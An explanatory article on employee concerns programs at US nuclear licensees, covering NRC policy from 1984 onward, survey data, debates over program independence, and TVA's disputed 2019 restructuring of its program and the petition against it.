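# Employee concerns programs at nuclear licensees

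## What an employee concerns program is

An employee concerns program (ECP) is a channel, run by a nuclear company itself, through which workers can raise safety issues with someone other than the supervisors and managers who direct their work (known in the industry as line management). Workers can usually ask the program not to give line management their names. The programs' names vary by company. Detroit Edison called its early version SAFETEAM, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, has had a Concerns Resolution Program. The programs also vary in substance, and a federal review, NRC (1994), applied the term to any "publicized method", minimal or extensive, for raising concerns inside a company without involving the normal supervisors.

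Most of these companies operate power reactors. They are called "licensees" because each holds a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear sites. The NRC also uses the word for applicants and the holders of certain certificates. It holds licensees responsible for how their contractors treat people who raise concerns.

### The routes open to a worker

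Suppose a maintenance technician runs a routine test on a valve that has to close in an emergency. The valve passes, but the technician suspects that the test, as written, would pass almost any valve. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Futility at the Utility* (2007) describes a similar problem at Detroit Edison's Fermi 2 reactor, where workers spent over two decades wrongly testing the system that senses a power failure and starts the emergency diesel generators.

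The obvious step is to tell the supervisor. According to the NRC review, nuclear workers raise hundreds of concerns a day, and most go no further than a colleague, a supervisor or a routine report. The review considers telling the supervisor the best approach because the person responsible hears of the problem immediately and can act on it. It also uses a similar case, a technician with a faulty pump, to show how the conversation can go wrong. The technician may explain the problem badly, or the supervisor may listen badly. They may already dislike each other, or only one of them may have seen the problem. A tight schedule makes all of this worse. A technician who loses the argument must then drop the matter or go over the supervisor's head. A technician who does go higher may see any later friction as retaliation, even if the supervisor never finds out.

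The technician can also record the doubt in the corrective action program, which every plant has for recording, ranking and fixing ordinary problems. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests putting forms or computer terminals around the site and screening the reports, which may include asking whether the equipment can still do its job and whether the company must report the matter. A doubtful valve test would normally go into this program. Filing a report creates a record and requires somebody to decide how serious the problem is, but the report often carries the technician's name and has to wait in a queue. TVA's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) asked 335 employees and contractors about that utility's corrective action program. The OIG's *Concerns Resolution Program* (2006) found that only about 60% in either group believed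 it was effective in correcting problems, down from just under 70% two years earlier. Some complained that people filed reports on trivial matters, that the process sometimes missed the root cause, or that colleagues used reports to punish each other.

The technician could also go to a more senior manager, if the company has an open-door policy, or to the quality assurance group, the in-house checkers that every power reactor must have. Either can take a fresh look at the problem and has some standing to challenge the supervisor's view. But neither is set up to keep the technician's identity confidential, and the NRC has pointed out that first-line supervisors can come to see people who bypass them as "problem employees". Quality assurance staff may not feel safe themselves. When TVA OIG looked at the utility's Nuclear Oversight group, all the staff said they would report a nuclear safety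 problem, but some said they feared retaliation for raising issues.

An ECP is meant to fill this gap. The technician can report confidentially, in which case the program knows who made the report but gives the name only to those who need it, or anonymously, in which case even the program doesn't know. Somebody outside the work group then investigates and, in most programs, reports back. This can be slower and less precise than raising the concern directly, because the program has to pass it on to people who understand the valve. If only three technicians ever run that test, a description exact enough to investigate may also identify the one who complained. But removing detail can make the concern harder to resolve, and line managers at TVA (1987) said that measures to protect identities sometimes left them with too little information to answer a concern properly. Some employees also distrusted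 the programs. Several people told the 1993 federal reviewers that ECPs existed only to let management know who was complaining. Most of the employees who commented had bad experiences or already had a low opinion of the programs, so their comments don't show how common this suspicion was.

The technician can also go outside the company to the NRC by speaking to an inspector, sending an email or calling a hotline. The doubt then becomes an allegation, the NRC's term for an unverified concern reported to it. According to an NRC brochure for workers, a coordinator normally sends an acknowledgement within 30 days, and a board of NRC staff and managers makes an initial judgement of how serious the matter is and who should examine it. If the evaluation takes longer than six months, the technician gets a letter explaining its status.

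A worker who takes a concern to the NRC can have it judged by someone the plant manager doesn't employ. But the NRC's policy is to ask the company for a written evaluation when possible and appropriate, after considering any objection from the worker, so the concern may well return to the plant. The agency tries hard to protect workers' names but doesn't guarantee it. A court order or an overriding safety issue can force disclosure, and if the worker claims retaliation, the NRC will disclose the name to investigate. The 1993 reviewers found that many workers saw contacting the agency as a potentially "career-limiting" act.

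Whether the technician takes any of these routes depends a good deal on the workplace. The NRC calls a good workplace a safety conscious work environment, where people feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. In a chilled work environment, they hold back. The 2005 guidance defined "chilled" only by fear of retaliation, while the brochure adds that defensive or ineffective responses can also stop the flow of information. The addition matters because technicians also stay silent when they expect nothing to happen.

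### Why the regulator relies on workers and sends them to the company first

At the time of the 1993 review, the NRC oversaw more than 100 nuclear power plants and over 6,000 other users of nuclear material, and the reviewers said it could examine only a small percentage of their activities. According to the current brochure for workers, inspectors still see just a sample of each day's activity. An inspector may miss the valve test entirely, or may watch it on an occasion when the valve passes.

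Workers have told the NRC about serious problems it didn't know about. Concerns about inattentive operators at the Peach Bottom plant led the NRC to order it to shut down. An employee of Radiation Technology, a New Jersey company, reported that someone had bypassed the safety interlocks on a large irradiator, and the NRC stopped operations there too. The NRC review also found that employees who came forward had revealed several industry-wide problems with fire barriers, pressure transmitters and water-level instruments. These cases are good evidence that workers know things inspectors don't, but they aren't evidence for company-run programs, because in each case the information reached the regulator directly.

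The NRC nonetheless wants employees to take most concerns to the company. Its 1996 policy statement, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns*, still governs the subject and explains why. The licensee, not the government, has primary responsibility for safe operation. It also knows the equipment and has the people to fix it, so it should be able to settle concerns sooner. The statement describes the NRC as "a safety valve", not a substitute forum. Employees may go to the agency at any time, but it expects that they will normally have told their employer first or at the same time.

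When the NRC published a draft in 1995, critics argued that that expectation would discourage people from coming to the agency at all. In response, the NRC deleted a sentence saying that, except in limited situations, workers who went to the regulator still had a duty to inform their employer. It also warned companies that it would look closely at any punishment of a worker for skipping the internal route, but it kept its general preference for that route. The preference is sensible for the valve, which the company's engineers can inspect that afternoon. It is harder to defend when the concern is about the managers who would have to deal with it, which is the argument for an internal channel that those managers don't control.

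### How the programs began

The NRC was pressing for programs of this kind by February 1984. Complaints of retaliation had recently risen, and the NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-08* (1984) suggested that employers could have prevented some of them. Workers often went to the NRC when their company had no effective program for soliciting and resolving safety concerns, and others went because nobody had told them that the company had already dealt with the issue. The NRC urged reactor owners, suppliers and engineering firms to make sure that "a mechanism exists" for raising safety issues and that employees knew about it. It reasoned that fewer concerns would become allegations if companies resolved problems openly.

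Some owners had a more immediate motive, to get a new plant licensed. A trade article of the period, *Speak up now, Detroit Edison tells nuclear project construction workers*, presents SAFETEAM as a way to avoid last-minute allegations at the licensing hearings for Fermi 2. In the first year, a fifth of the workers raised 1,300 concerns in confidential interviews. About 80% rested on rumour and took nearly 20 hours to check. If that means 20 hours each, checking the rumours took roughly ten working years. The company still thought the program worthwhile, because some concerns were valid and led to corrections, mostly on nuclear safety. NRC staff told the commissioners that the utility had taken "a major step forward", though the NRC's transcript also records talk of soft spots. The agency's investigators also reviewed the program, and Weil (1985), in *Office of Investigations' Review of the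 Fermi Safeteam*, passed their report to the officials overseeing reactor projects.

TVA started its program under heavier pressure. In April 1985, as its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was preparing to load fuel, the NRC and several members of Congress told the utility that employees were bringing safety complaints to them for fear of retaliation if they spoke to plant officials. TVA hired an outside firm, Quality Technology Company, to interview the workforce. According to the NRC's *Inspection of Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Employee Concerns Program* (1985), about 5,000 interviews were planned, the firm kept the files that could identify anyone, TVA had no access to those files, and investigators received summaries without identifying details. The ordinary line organisation still worked out the corrective action.

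Nobody had explained well that managers would prepare the answers. Many workers had assumed that the outside firm would investigate everything, and according to TVA's own account, they felt betrayed when they learned otherwise. By the time a permanent ECP took over on 1 February 1986, TVA had a backlog of more than 5,800 concerns and had to set up a separate task group to work through it.

According to the same account, a concerns program "proves itself adequate only when it makes itself redundant", by restoring trust in line management until nobody needs a separate channel. The NRC came to a different view, accepting in its 1996 statement that even in a generally good workplace some people will not be comfortable with the normal route, and that this doesn't make their concerns less legitimate. TVA's program was still running twenty years after it opened, which fits the NRC's view better.

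The push for a national policy came in 1993, after the NRC's inspector general found that the agency's handling of retaliation complaints did not adequately protect workers. In July of that year, the agency appointed a team to review the matter. The team held public meetings near plants in Texas, Arizona, Connecticut and Tennessee, wrote to about 300 people who had filed complaints or raised concerns and to their lawyers, and had inspectors survey the existing ECPs. It concluded that the NRC had not done enough within its powers to create a climate in which employees felt free to speak. It thought all major licensees should have some "safety net" outside the normal process. The team asked for a policy statement rather than a rule, because the things that make an ECP work, such as credibility and management support, are hard to secure by inspection or order.

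In a policy statement issued on 14 May 1996, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked licensees both to build a workplace where people take concerns straight to their supervisors and to make sure that other channels are "accessible, credible, and effective". It listed employee concerns programs among those channels, along with open-door policies, quality assurance groups and ombudsmen. The statement created no new requirement, although retaliation was already illegal and the NRC could punish it. The NRC has gone further in particular cases, such as at Millstone in Connecticut, where it ordered third-party oversight of the company's program. Its general position has hardly changed in thirty years. The NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* page, last reviewed in December 2025, still refers licensees to the 1996 statement and to guidance from 2005.

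### TVA and where the evidence comes from

Much of the public data on ECPs comes from TVA, which the Associated Press (2017) describes as the nation's largest public utility. TVA operates three nuclear plants, Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar. They produced about a third of its power supply in the year to September 2025, according to figures in TVA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2025).

Unlike a private operator, TVA has a federal inspector general, whose office audits and investigates the utility and publishes much of what it finds. TVA's board created the office in October 1985 (TVA OIG, 2020), while the Watts Bar interviews were under way, and a 1988 amendment to the Inspector General Act established it in law. The President now nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms the nominee, as with the one who took office in 2022. Soon after its creation, the office began work on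 Watts Bar. It was able to investigate 389 of the 775 concerns it faced, and it judged 72% of those 389 either invalid or unsupported by evidence.

TVA has regular data on its concerns program because it promised the NRC in 1986 that its inspector general would review the program periodically. From 1994 the office did this in a standard way, surveying the workforce and reading closed case files, so results can be compared across years. Private operators have much less reason to publish such a record. But TVA is federally owned and its program began in a crisis, so its figures may not hold for the rest of the industry. Most of the evidence is also American and reflects one regulator and one country's employment law, so the numbers and rules may not apply to reactors elsewhere.

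## Deciding whether to have a program and what it covers

Most nuclear companies had an ECP before the NRC formally asked for one. The best count comes from 1993, when the NRC's resident and regional inspectors filled in a standard questionnaire for the team reviewing how the agency protected workers. They covered 84 sites, 72 with power reactors and 12 that processed uranium or made reactor fuel, and recorded a program at 73 (87%). The exceptions were nine reactor sites, including Palisades, Pilgrim and Surry, and two fuel facilities.

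Among the sites with a program, the inspectors recorded the following coverage:

| What the program covered | All sites | Reactor sites | Fuel facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical concerns | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Administrative concerns | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| Personnel concerns | 82% | 81% | 90% |
| All the licensee's employees | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All contractors | 89% | 92% | 70% |
| Contractors must have their own program | 12% | 10% | 30% |

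Only ten fuel facilities had a program, so each one accounts for ten percentage points in the last column.

### What a "yes" could hide

These figures are good evidence of how many companies said they had a program, but weak evidence of what workers could actually use. Inspectors often added comments instead of a plain yes or no, and the reviewers had to judge which comments counted as a yes. The wording of the questions also mattered. Inspectors recorded 82% of programs as "for" personnel issues, but only 63% as "designed for" them in a question that also mentioned union grievances. The NRC had inspected only about a third of the programs, so it had little to check most of the answers against.

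One completed questionnaire in the NRC's *Employee Concerns Programs* (1993) describes the program at the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, which was a telephone hotline with a locked tape recorder. A part-time clerk and a part-time quality assurance engineer ran it, and a manager stepped in when necessary. Three managers gave the inspector the answers by telephone.

At a Siemens fuel plant in Richland, Washington, employees normally took a concern to their manager, then to higher managers if that failed, and finally to the director of employee relations, whom they could also approach directly. The workers the inspector talked to there generally knew these steps but didn't know that a formal program existed. The survey still counted the plant as having a program, although the review team defined one as a "publicized method". Both sites also reported that their program was independent of line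 management, even though line managers at both helped follow up concerns. Two questionnaires are too few to show how many of the 73 programs had similar weaknesses.

### Nuclear safety only, or any concern

Some companies limit the program to nuclear safety and quality. An operator with several nuclear sites describes its program this way in *Nuclear Employee Concerns Program*. A narrow program lets the staff specialise and leaves complaints about pay or promotion to the personnel department and the union, which have their own procedures. Staff who spend much of their time on overtime disputes may be slow to investigate a safety problem such as a bad weld.

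The NRC team was more worried about programs that were too narrow. Some companies accepted only "safety-related" concerns. In regulation, that term roughly covers the equipment and work needed to prevent a serious accident or limit its effects. A worker who had seen lax site security or careless radiation practices might conclude that the program didn't cover those problems, although the NRC regulates both.

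Workers also can't always tell what kind of concern they have. A move to the night shift is a personnel matter, but if it comes a week after the worker reported a faulty valve, it may be illegal retaliation. A program that turns away personnel complaints could miss this. It therefore seems better to accept any concern and let the program's staff sort them. The Siemens plant did roughly this, sending safety matters to its safety manager and the rest to employee relations. In the survey, 93% of programs took both safety and non-safety issues.

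### One program for contractors, or separate ones

Contractors' employees need a way to raise concerns at least as much as the licensee's own staff. The review team found that at many licensees, most allegations of harassment and intimidation came from contractors. These workers have little job security, and their supervisors are under pressure over cost and schedule. The team also recognised that some might raise a concern to avoid a legitimate layoff, or because the plant did things differently from their last one.

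The case for separate programs is that the contractor employs the workers and makes the decisions about their jobs. When the NRC suggested in 2004 that licensees review some of those decisions, two commenters objected that a licensee could become liable as a joint employer. The NRC staff rejected the objection because the agency holds licensees responsible for work done under their licence, whoever does it. But the staff agreed that not all small contractors could afford formal programs to encourage people to speak up.

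A single program run by the licensee avoids that expense, and a welder on site for six weeks has only one telephone number to learn. It also gives the licensee information it might otherwise miss. The 1993 reviewers knew of several cases in which a licensee didn't know about retaliation complaints made to the Department of Labor about its contractors. Some licensees that had faced NRC enforcement wrote contracts requiring contractors to report such complaints, share the results of any investigation and tell their workers about the licensee's program and the NRC. A shared program backed by clauses like these looks like the stronger arrangement, and most sites had at least the shared program. Under the NRC's 2005 guidance, a licensee could expect a contractor either to maintain its own effective program for preventing retaliation and encouraging concerns or to adopt the licensee's.

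### A formal program or an open door

The review team accepted that some sites might not need a formal ECP. If a site had little or no history of harassment and dealt with problems very well, a strong quality assurance group and a defined way to reach senior managers might be enough. The NRC later added other considerations, including the number of employees and the complexity and hazards of the work. In 2005 it said informal practices might suit an organisation with only a few employees or a very simple management structure.

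Cost is the obvious argument for an informal arrangement. The Siemens plant recorded 30 concerns in three years, fewer than one a month, which is hardly enough work for a full-time investigator. On a small site, people may also work out who complained, even if the program keeps names confidential.

An open-door policy offers no anonymity, and it fails when the concern is about the senior manager whose door is open. A clean history is also an unreliable test of whether a site needs a program, because people may have been too afraid to complain. A hotline like Shoreham's could be a cheap compromise. It needed only part-time staff, callers could leave a message without giving a name, and the company posted its response on site for 30 days.

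### Why the NRC doesn't require a program

The 1993 team preferred a policy statement to a regulation because independence and credibility are hard to impose from outside. Employees' beliefs about a program mattered most. Even a program with careful procedures, generous resources and wide publicity could be nearly useless if employees thought managers secretly opposed it. The team also expected the right design to vary with a plant's history, labour relations and contractors. It urged caution about ordering particular features, even at a site with a known retaliation problem.

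Many who commented to the team disagreed, arguing that if programs were needed, a policy statement was too weak to bring them about. Some suggested that the NRC take part directly in each program. Others wanted every licensee to have an "independent safety advocate", licensed separately by the NRC and directly responsible to it. Such an advocate would be far more independent than anyone on the plant manager's staff. But the job would be close to an NRC inspector's, and workers afraid to be seen talking to the NRC might avoid the advocate too.

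The team's argument is stronger against detailed rules than against a simple requirement to have a program. The NRC already requires every power reactor to have a quality assurance organisation, which also needs management support to be useful. The practical case for a simple rule was still weak, because it would have affected only the 11 sites without a program, and those sites could have complied with a program their workers didn't know about.

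### The 1997 proposal

The NRC reopened the question in February 1997 by asking for comments on a standard approach, which it could adopt as a regulation, a change to its enforcement policy or another policy statement. Allegation figures for the whole industry and an independent review of Millstone had suggested that some licensees weren't meeting the expectations in the 1996 policy statement.

The draft text would have required reactor licensees to maintain a safety conscious work environment, but it wouldn't have required all of them to have an ECP. The NRC would have watched for signs of trouble, such as findings of retaliation, breaches of confidentiality, or a rise in allegations to the agency while few people used the company's own program. No single sign would have been decisive. If the NRC's executive director judged from the whole picture that a licensee had failed, the agency could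 have ordered it to do one or more of the following:

- set up a formal ECP, if it didn't have one
- commission an independent survey of the workforce
- create an independent oversight group
- adopt a "holding period", in which a worker who complained of retaliation would keep pay and benefits while the company, and then the Department of Labor, looked into it.

The NRC expected that publishing the possible remedies in advance would make it harder for companies to challenge an order as arbitrary. Companies with well-run workplaces would not have had to meet the detailed requirements.

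Industry officials disliked the proposal. For *Nuclear Power Safety* (1997), the GAO, Congress's audit office, interviewed officials from companies with 52 of the country's 110 reactor units. They pointed out that a large number of allegations could mean that a plant was badly managed, or that its workers felt free to speak. Industry lawyers also thought the NRC was overstepping its authority by telling managers how to behave. The interviews probably overstate discontent across the industry, because the GAO sought out companies involved in major retaliation rulings, and officials without recent cases had few complaints about the system. The objection about allegation numbers is still a good one, although the NRC had itself warned against interpreting any one figure in isolation.

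The NRC received 31 comments on the plan, and almost all the commenters said the agency's existing powers were enough. According to the NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment; Withdrawal of Proposal* (1998), the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, called the plan an "unjustified radical departure from existing policy". The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the industry, also opposed it, because it thought the 1996 statement would be sufficient if the NRC enforced its existing regulations rigorously and consistently. A local branch of the electrical workers' union supported the plan and considered the current regulations inadequate. Another commenter, Cheney & Associates, thought similar strategies had failed before because neither the government nor the companies had respected them.

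All four commissioners voted to withdraw the proposal, according to the NRC voting record, and the agency announced the decision in February 1998. The agency wanted to choose its response case by case and already had the power to issue orders and fines. It also decided not to require holding periods, citing legal doubts and the risk that employees would abuse them, but it encouraged companies to use them voluntarily.

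The NRC kept its power to order changes at a failing site, as it had at Millstone in October 1996, but companies and workers lost the chance of a published standard for when it would step in. The majority also wanted to keep looking for early signs of trouble, though Commissioner Nils Diaz objected that the agency had more urgent licensing work. That July, Callan (1998), the head of the NRC's staff, gave the commissioners several ways to look for these signs in *Proposed Options for Assessing a Licensee's Safety Conscious Work Environment*.

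### The industry guide and the 2005 guidance

The next dispute was over a much milder document. In March 2003 the commissioners told their staff to write guidance on the best ways to encourage people to raise concerns. Industry representatives replied that the industry should write any such guidance. It already had a guide to ECPs, NEI 97-05, first revised in January 2002, according to an NRC notice (2004).

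NEI was working on a second revision. Its vice-president for nuclear operations, Dugger (2004), in *Good Practices*, presented the draft as a "tool kit" of checklists, examples, training material and job descriptions. It listed the core characteristics of a program:

- separate from the company's other programs and independent of line management
- run by people with sufficient expertise
- clear about its scope
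- appropriately confidential
- responsible for seeing that people get feedback
- visible and accountable.

The NRC staff read the first revision of the industry guide and the draft of the second, and agreed that both contained important elements. The staff still wanted a separate NRC document because the industry guide mainly covered ECPs at power plants, while the NRC's would apply to any licensee or contractor and to every process for raising and fixing problems.

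NEI made its fullest objections in a letter that November. Dugger (2004), in *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment*, warned that inspectors would treat the guidance as a "de facto standard" whatever the NRC called it. He also thought it intruded on management, for instance by suggesting that senior managers review every disciplinary action above an oral reprimand. He argued that small companies couldn't afford many of the practices, while reactor operators would spend money on them just to avoid looking careless. He quoted former NRC chairman Richard Meserve, who had warned in 2002 that over-regulation could lead companies to settle for the minimum. NEI's suggested rewrite would let licensees choose between an ECP, an ombudsman, a hotline and an open-door policy.

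The NRC received 17 comments on the draft. Seven raised the same concern about a de facto standard, while one asked the agency to make the guidance binding on all plants. The NRC staff replied that guidance can't impose requirements. They reworded many of the "should" statements as suggestions, removed the passage on which managers should review which punishments, and promised to tell inspectors not to use the document to assess companies. The guidance went ahead despite the industry's opposition, but with most of the limits on its force that the industry wanted.

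In Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-18, published in August 2005, the NRC said that a safety conscious work environment is "expected, although not required by regulation". An employee concerns program (ECP) is only one way to support such an environment, and the NRC described ECPs as useful for organisations large enough to run them. In a single paragraph of practical advice on ECPs, the NRC suggested that workers be able to walk in, call a hotline or use a drop box, and that the office be easy to find but not so visible that workers can't visit discreetly. It also wanted concerns to get the same checks as reports in the corrective action program, and senior managers to hear regularly about what the ECP is finding.

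The industry has since written guides on related subjects. Lackey (2010) presented NEI 09-12, a guide for new construction sites, in *Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment*. NEI 09-07, which the NRC has posted online, covers how to monitor safety culture and includes ECP data among the evidence for a site to consider.

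## Making the program independent of management

The industry's guide to ECPs lists independence from line management as a core characteristic, and most companies already claimed it in 1993. In that year's survey, NRC inspectors recorded 82% of reactor programs as independent and 35% as using outside consultants. The figures for fuel facilities were 70% and 20%. The NRC team's summary put the overall share of independent programs at about three-quarters, and it counted programs that used consultants only occasionally.

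Most people who commented to the team on independence took it to mean that the program reported to a senior corporate official and got its technical expertise from third parties instead of line managers. Many of the programs counted as independent probably lacked third-party expertise, since so few used consultants.

Commenters also complained that some programs were independent of management only in how they received concerns. A technician who doubted a valve test, for example, could tell somebody outside the chain of command, but that person would automatically pass the concern back to line management, and the manager responsible for the test might judge it. Workers at Watts Bar felt betrayed by a similar arrangement in 1985. Sending a concern to line management is a problem mainly when nobody outside line management checks the answer.

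### Six parts of independence

A claim of independence is easier to check as six narrower questions. The options below run roughly from the least independent to the most.

| Question | Options | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the program report to? | The site vice-president; the department that deals with the NRC; an executive who doesn't run plants; the board | Organisation chart |
| Who sets its budget and its staff's pay? | The site; the corporate nuclear division; somebody outside that division | Budget, appointment and appraisal records |
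| Who investigates? | The managers of the work in question; company lawyers or personnel staff; the program's own staff; an outside body | Case file |
| Who decides that a case is closed? | The manager who answered the concern; the program; the program, with an appeal for the worker | Sign-off in the case file |
| Who can edit the findings? | Any manager who sees a draft; managers, but only to correct facts; nobody outside the program | Successive drafts |
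| Who audits the program? | Its own staff; a consultant whom management picks; a body that management can't dismiss | Audit contract and report |

An employee concerns program will struggle to investigate the site vice-president if it reports to that person. Moving the program to headquarters helps only if the executive there has no stake in the findings. At TVA, the program at one point became a part-time duty of the corporate licensing department, which deals with the NRC and has an interest in good inspection results. Geoff Cook, a licensing manager, took over the program before a major inspection at Browns Ferry and later described the preparations at a public meeting. "We put a smiley face on all of it," he said, though he maintained that the assessment of the program had been honest (NRC, *Category 1 Public Hearing*, 2020).

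A company can weaken a program without changing whom it reports to. According to Cook, the program had ended up with the licensing department because TVA downgraded the ECP manager's post and the manager retired. Staff can also lose their independence if they are worried about their next job. An investigator who expects to return to the plant in two years will need the goodwill of the managers there. A separate budget and a career path outside the plant reduce this pressure, but neither can stop top executives from abolishing the jobs.

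Line managers who investigate a concern know the equipment but may be reviewing their own decisions, while company lawyers have interviewing skills but represent the company. An outside investigator has more distance, though management usually chooses the firm and decides whether to hire it again. The choice of investigator was disputed at TVA in 2019, after the company's own ECP staff alleged a chilled work environment. Deanna Fults, one of the program's managers, told the NRC that TVA first planned to use a company lawyer. After somebody filed an anonymous report questioning the lawyer's independence, TVA turned to Oak Ridge Associated Universities, a research consortium. Fults objected that Oak Ridge already did survey work for TVA. By her account, TVA closed her objection without action and sent her the definition of "independent" from its procedures.

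Whoever closes a case also decides which question the investigation had to answer. Frank Bausmer, a retired quality control inspector at Sequoyah, told the same meeting that he had failed a contract inspector on an assessment in 2015, and that somebody later removed the record and signed Bausmer's name to other assessments. He said an ECP investigator assured him in 2020 that the weld that inspector had checked was sound. But Bausmer had complained about falsified records, and the investigator told him he wasn't entitled to know the outcome of that part. This is Bausmer's account, and TVA's speaker at the meeting didn't respond to it.

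The News Courier's *OSHA FILING* (2019) describes a clearer conflict of interest, from a legal complaint that three former ECP managers made against TVA. In October 2018, one of them had reported a chilled work environment in the Nuclear Oversight department. The former managers alleged that a quality assurance manager closed the report with no action, on instructions from the vice-president for nuclear oversight. The report was in the corrective action program, not the ECP, but an ECP that lets managers close cases about their own departments has the same weakness.

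Managers have a legitimate reason to read draft investigation reports, since investigators can get dates, equipment and procedures wrong. But a manager who can edit a draft can also remove a finding or change "retaliation" to "poor communication". Edited investigations were among the problems at Watts Bar. A simple safeguard is to issue the program's findings as its staff wrote them and attach management's objections. Keeping every draft would also let an auditor see who changed what.

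The 1993 team found that few self-assessments were independent enough for employees to believe them. TVA's review of its new program in 2019–20 shows why the choice of auditor matters. Mark Richerson, the former ECP manager at Browns Ferry, said that the reviewer was a long-time TVA contractor who had helped change the program and who gave management the answer it wanted. Billie Garde, the lawyer for the former ECP managers, said that the same review had found the program badly deficient. It's hard to see how both descriptions can be right, but a reviewer with no part in the changes would have avoided Richerson's objection. TVA's inspector general is such a reviewer. A private operator would have to create a similar role, perhaps by having its board choose the auditor.

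### What TVA changed in 2019

TVA replaced its ECP staff while the NRC was watching it closely. The NRC had sent TVA a letter in March 2016 about a chilled work environment at Watts Bar, and had issued an order in 2017 that covered all three of TVA's nuclear plants. TVA hoped the new program would help get it off the NRC's watch list by the end of 2019, according to the Times Free Press' *Changes to TVA's whistleblower program draw fire from critics*.

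On 13 May 2019 TVA told the ECP staff that it was eliminating their five positions, which were spread across the three plants and the corporate office. TVA's chief nuclear officer, Timothy Rausch, said that the company had fired nobody and was offering the staff other work, but that they didn't qualify for the redesigned posts (Associated Press, 2019). Four of the five hired a lawyer. The fifth was forced to retire, according to media reports cited in the News Courier's *NRC questioned over nuke oversight* (2019).

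According to the former managers, TVA designed the new posts for first-line craft supervisors, who directly supervise tradespeople such as electricians and pipefitters. Site vice-presidents would recommend candidates, who had to have good relations with both employees and management. Temporary staff ran the program for a few months, and the new team started work in the last quarter of 2019.

The program's work also changed. The old staff had surveyed workers, who could answer anonymously, and had investigated concerns themselves. Melody Babb, the former ECP manager at Sequoyah, had heard that the new representatives mostly walked around and talked to people one at a time, which can be confidential but not anonymous. In August 2019 TVA told the NRC that the program would take concerns to management unless they involved retaliation, harassment or a chilled work environment. Lochbaum (2020),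 in *Review of TVA Employee Concerns Program 2.206 Petition*, asked whether this was a real alternative to management or "simply a longer pathway" to it. Fults said TVA first planned to use company lawyers for serious cases and later switched to outside investigators. She said many workers saw those investigators as a way to get rid of unwanted employees.

TVA promised in a memo that ECP staff would "remain independent from management" in their reporting structure. Even if it kept that promise, it had changed the program's independence in other ways, by giving site vice-presidents a say in selecting ECP staff and by sending more concerns to line managers for an answer.

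### TVA's case for the change

Rausch argued that the old program was too reactive because it waited for problems to come in. He also cited criticism of its "inconsistent performance" in surveys and audits and from outside regulators. TVA also told employees that other successful utilities used a similar model.

Tony Williams, the site vice-president at Watts Bar, made the fullest defence at the NRC's meeting in June 2020. He had seen ECPs at five stations run by three utilities. Under TVA's old model, he said, workers had to seek out the staff, so problems built up until they needed a senior manager and a cumbersome process. Many workers didn't bother because they didn't think the program was effective. The new representatives had worked in the crafts, spent their time in the plant and knew which supervisor could fix a problem. If a worker wasn't satisfied with the first answer, the representatives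 took the matter to a higher level.

Greg Boerschig, TVA's vice-president of nuclear oversight, told managers that TVA would succeed when employees saw their own leaders solving their problems and the ECP was "truly a secondary path". That is close to the NRC's own policy, but fewer people using the ECP isn't evidence that it works for those who need it.

TVA and its critics disagreed about whether the old program had failed. Garde said that 90% of the employees who answered surveys about the program had confidence in it. Lochbaum pointed out that no public document explained which flaws the new version was meant to fix. Inza Hagine-Dyer, the program's former senior manager, agreed that it needed improvement and thought that staff with craft experience might be a good idea. But her team had drafted its own proposals before learning that management had already decided, and she wondered why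 TVA hadn't let the existing staff try the new model.

Cook doubted that success at one plant proved much about what would work at another. He had worked on improving the safety culture at San Onofre and watched a recovery at Palo Verde, and he thought that what worked at Palo Verde would have failed at San Onofre.

### The petition and the NRC's answers

Garde, who had served on an independent team that assessed the safety culture at Millstone, petitioned the NRC on 4 June 2019 and added to the petition on 10 June. She used a procedure known as a 2.206 petition, after the section of the federal regulations that lets anyone ask the agency to take enforcement action. She asked the NRC to do three things:

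- immediately remind all TVA employees of their right to raise safety concerns, and give them the NRC's telephone number and email address
- stop TVA from converting the program until it could show that the new version would report its findings truthfully, without interference from management
- make TVA present the new program to the NRC and the public, hold a public meeting, and tell TVA whether the plan met the NRC's earlier orders and best practice for ECPs.

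In its first public response, the NRC said the choice belonged to TVA. A spokesman told the Times Free Press that the agency expected every site to let employees raise concerns freely, but that "each licensee decides how best to ensure" this. The NRC answered formally on 5 July, when Hon (2019), in *Screening result of 2.206 petition regarding TVA ECP Changes*, told Garde that none of the requests justified immediate action because they didn't demonstrate an immediate safety concern. The NRC rejected the request for a reminder to employees because sending one would not be an enforcement action. It referred the other two requests to a review board and dealt with the retaliation claims separately.

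TVA claimed it had discussed its plan with the NRC "in detail", so Garde asked for the records. The agency searched four offices and found one document, a template for answering journalists, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2019). The discussions may still have happened, since people may have talked without writing anything down and the search left out the NRC's allegation files. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts also wrote to the NRC about the restructuring that July, urging it to do more to support a healthy work environment at TVA.

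The review board reached an initial view only in April 2020. Hon (2020), in *Initial Assessment Result of the 2.206 Petition Regarding TVA Employee Concern Program*, told Garde that the petition didn't qualify for review because NRC staff had already examined the issues. He cited inspections at Sequoyah in June 2019, Watts Bar in October and Browns Ferry in December. At Watts Bar, inspectors had concluded that TVA's changes, including those to the ECP, were continuing to improve the work environment. They had found that the new program caused no harm requiring regulatory action.

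Garde accepted the offer of a public meeting, which was held by telephone on 12 June 2020. By then she also wanted a change to TVA's licence that would put an independent team of experts in charge of assessing its culture for a time. She described this as a narrower version of the oversight at Millstone.

Lochbaum, who advised the petitioners without charge, criticized the timing of the NRC's answer. Under the agency's procedure, the board should have met to evaluate the petition within three weeks. Instead the NRC took ten months and then relied on inspections it had finished after the deadline. Craig Erlanger, who chaired the board, said the agency had waited to coordinate its answer with other inspections, investigations and enforcement at TVA.

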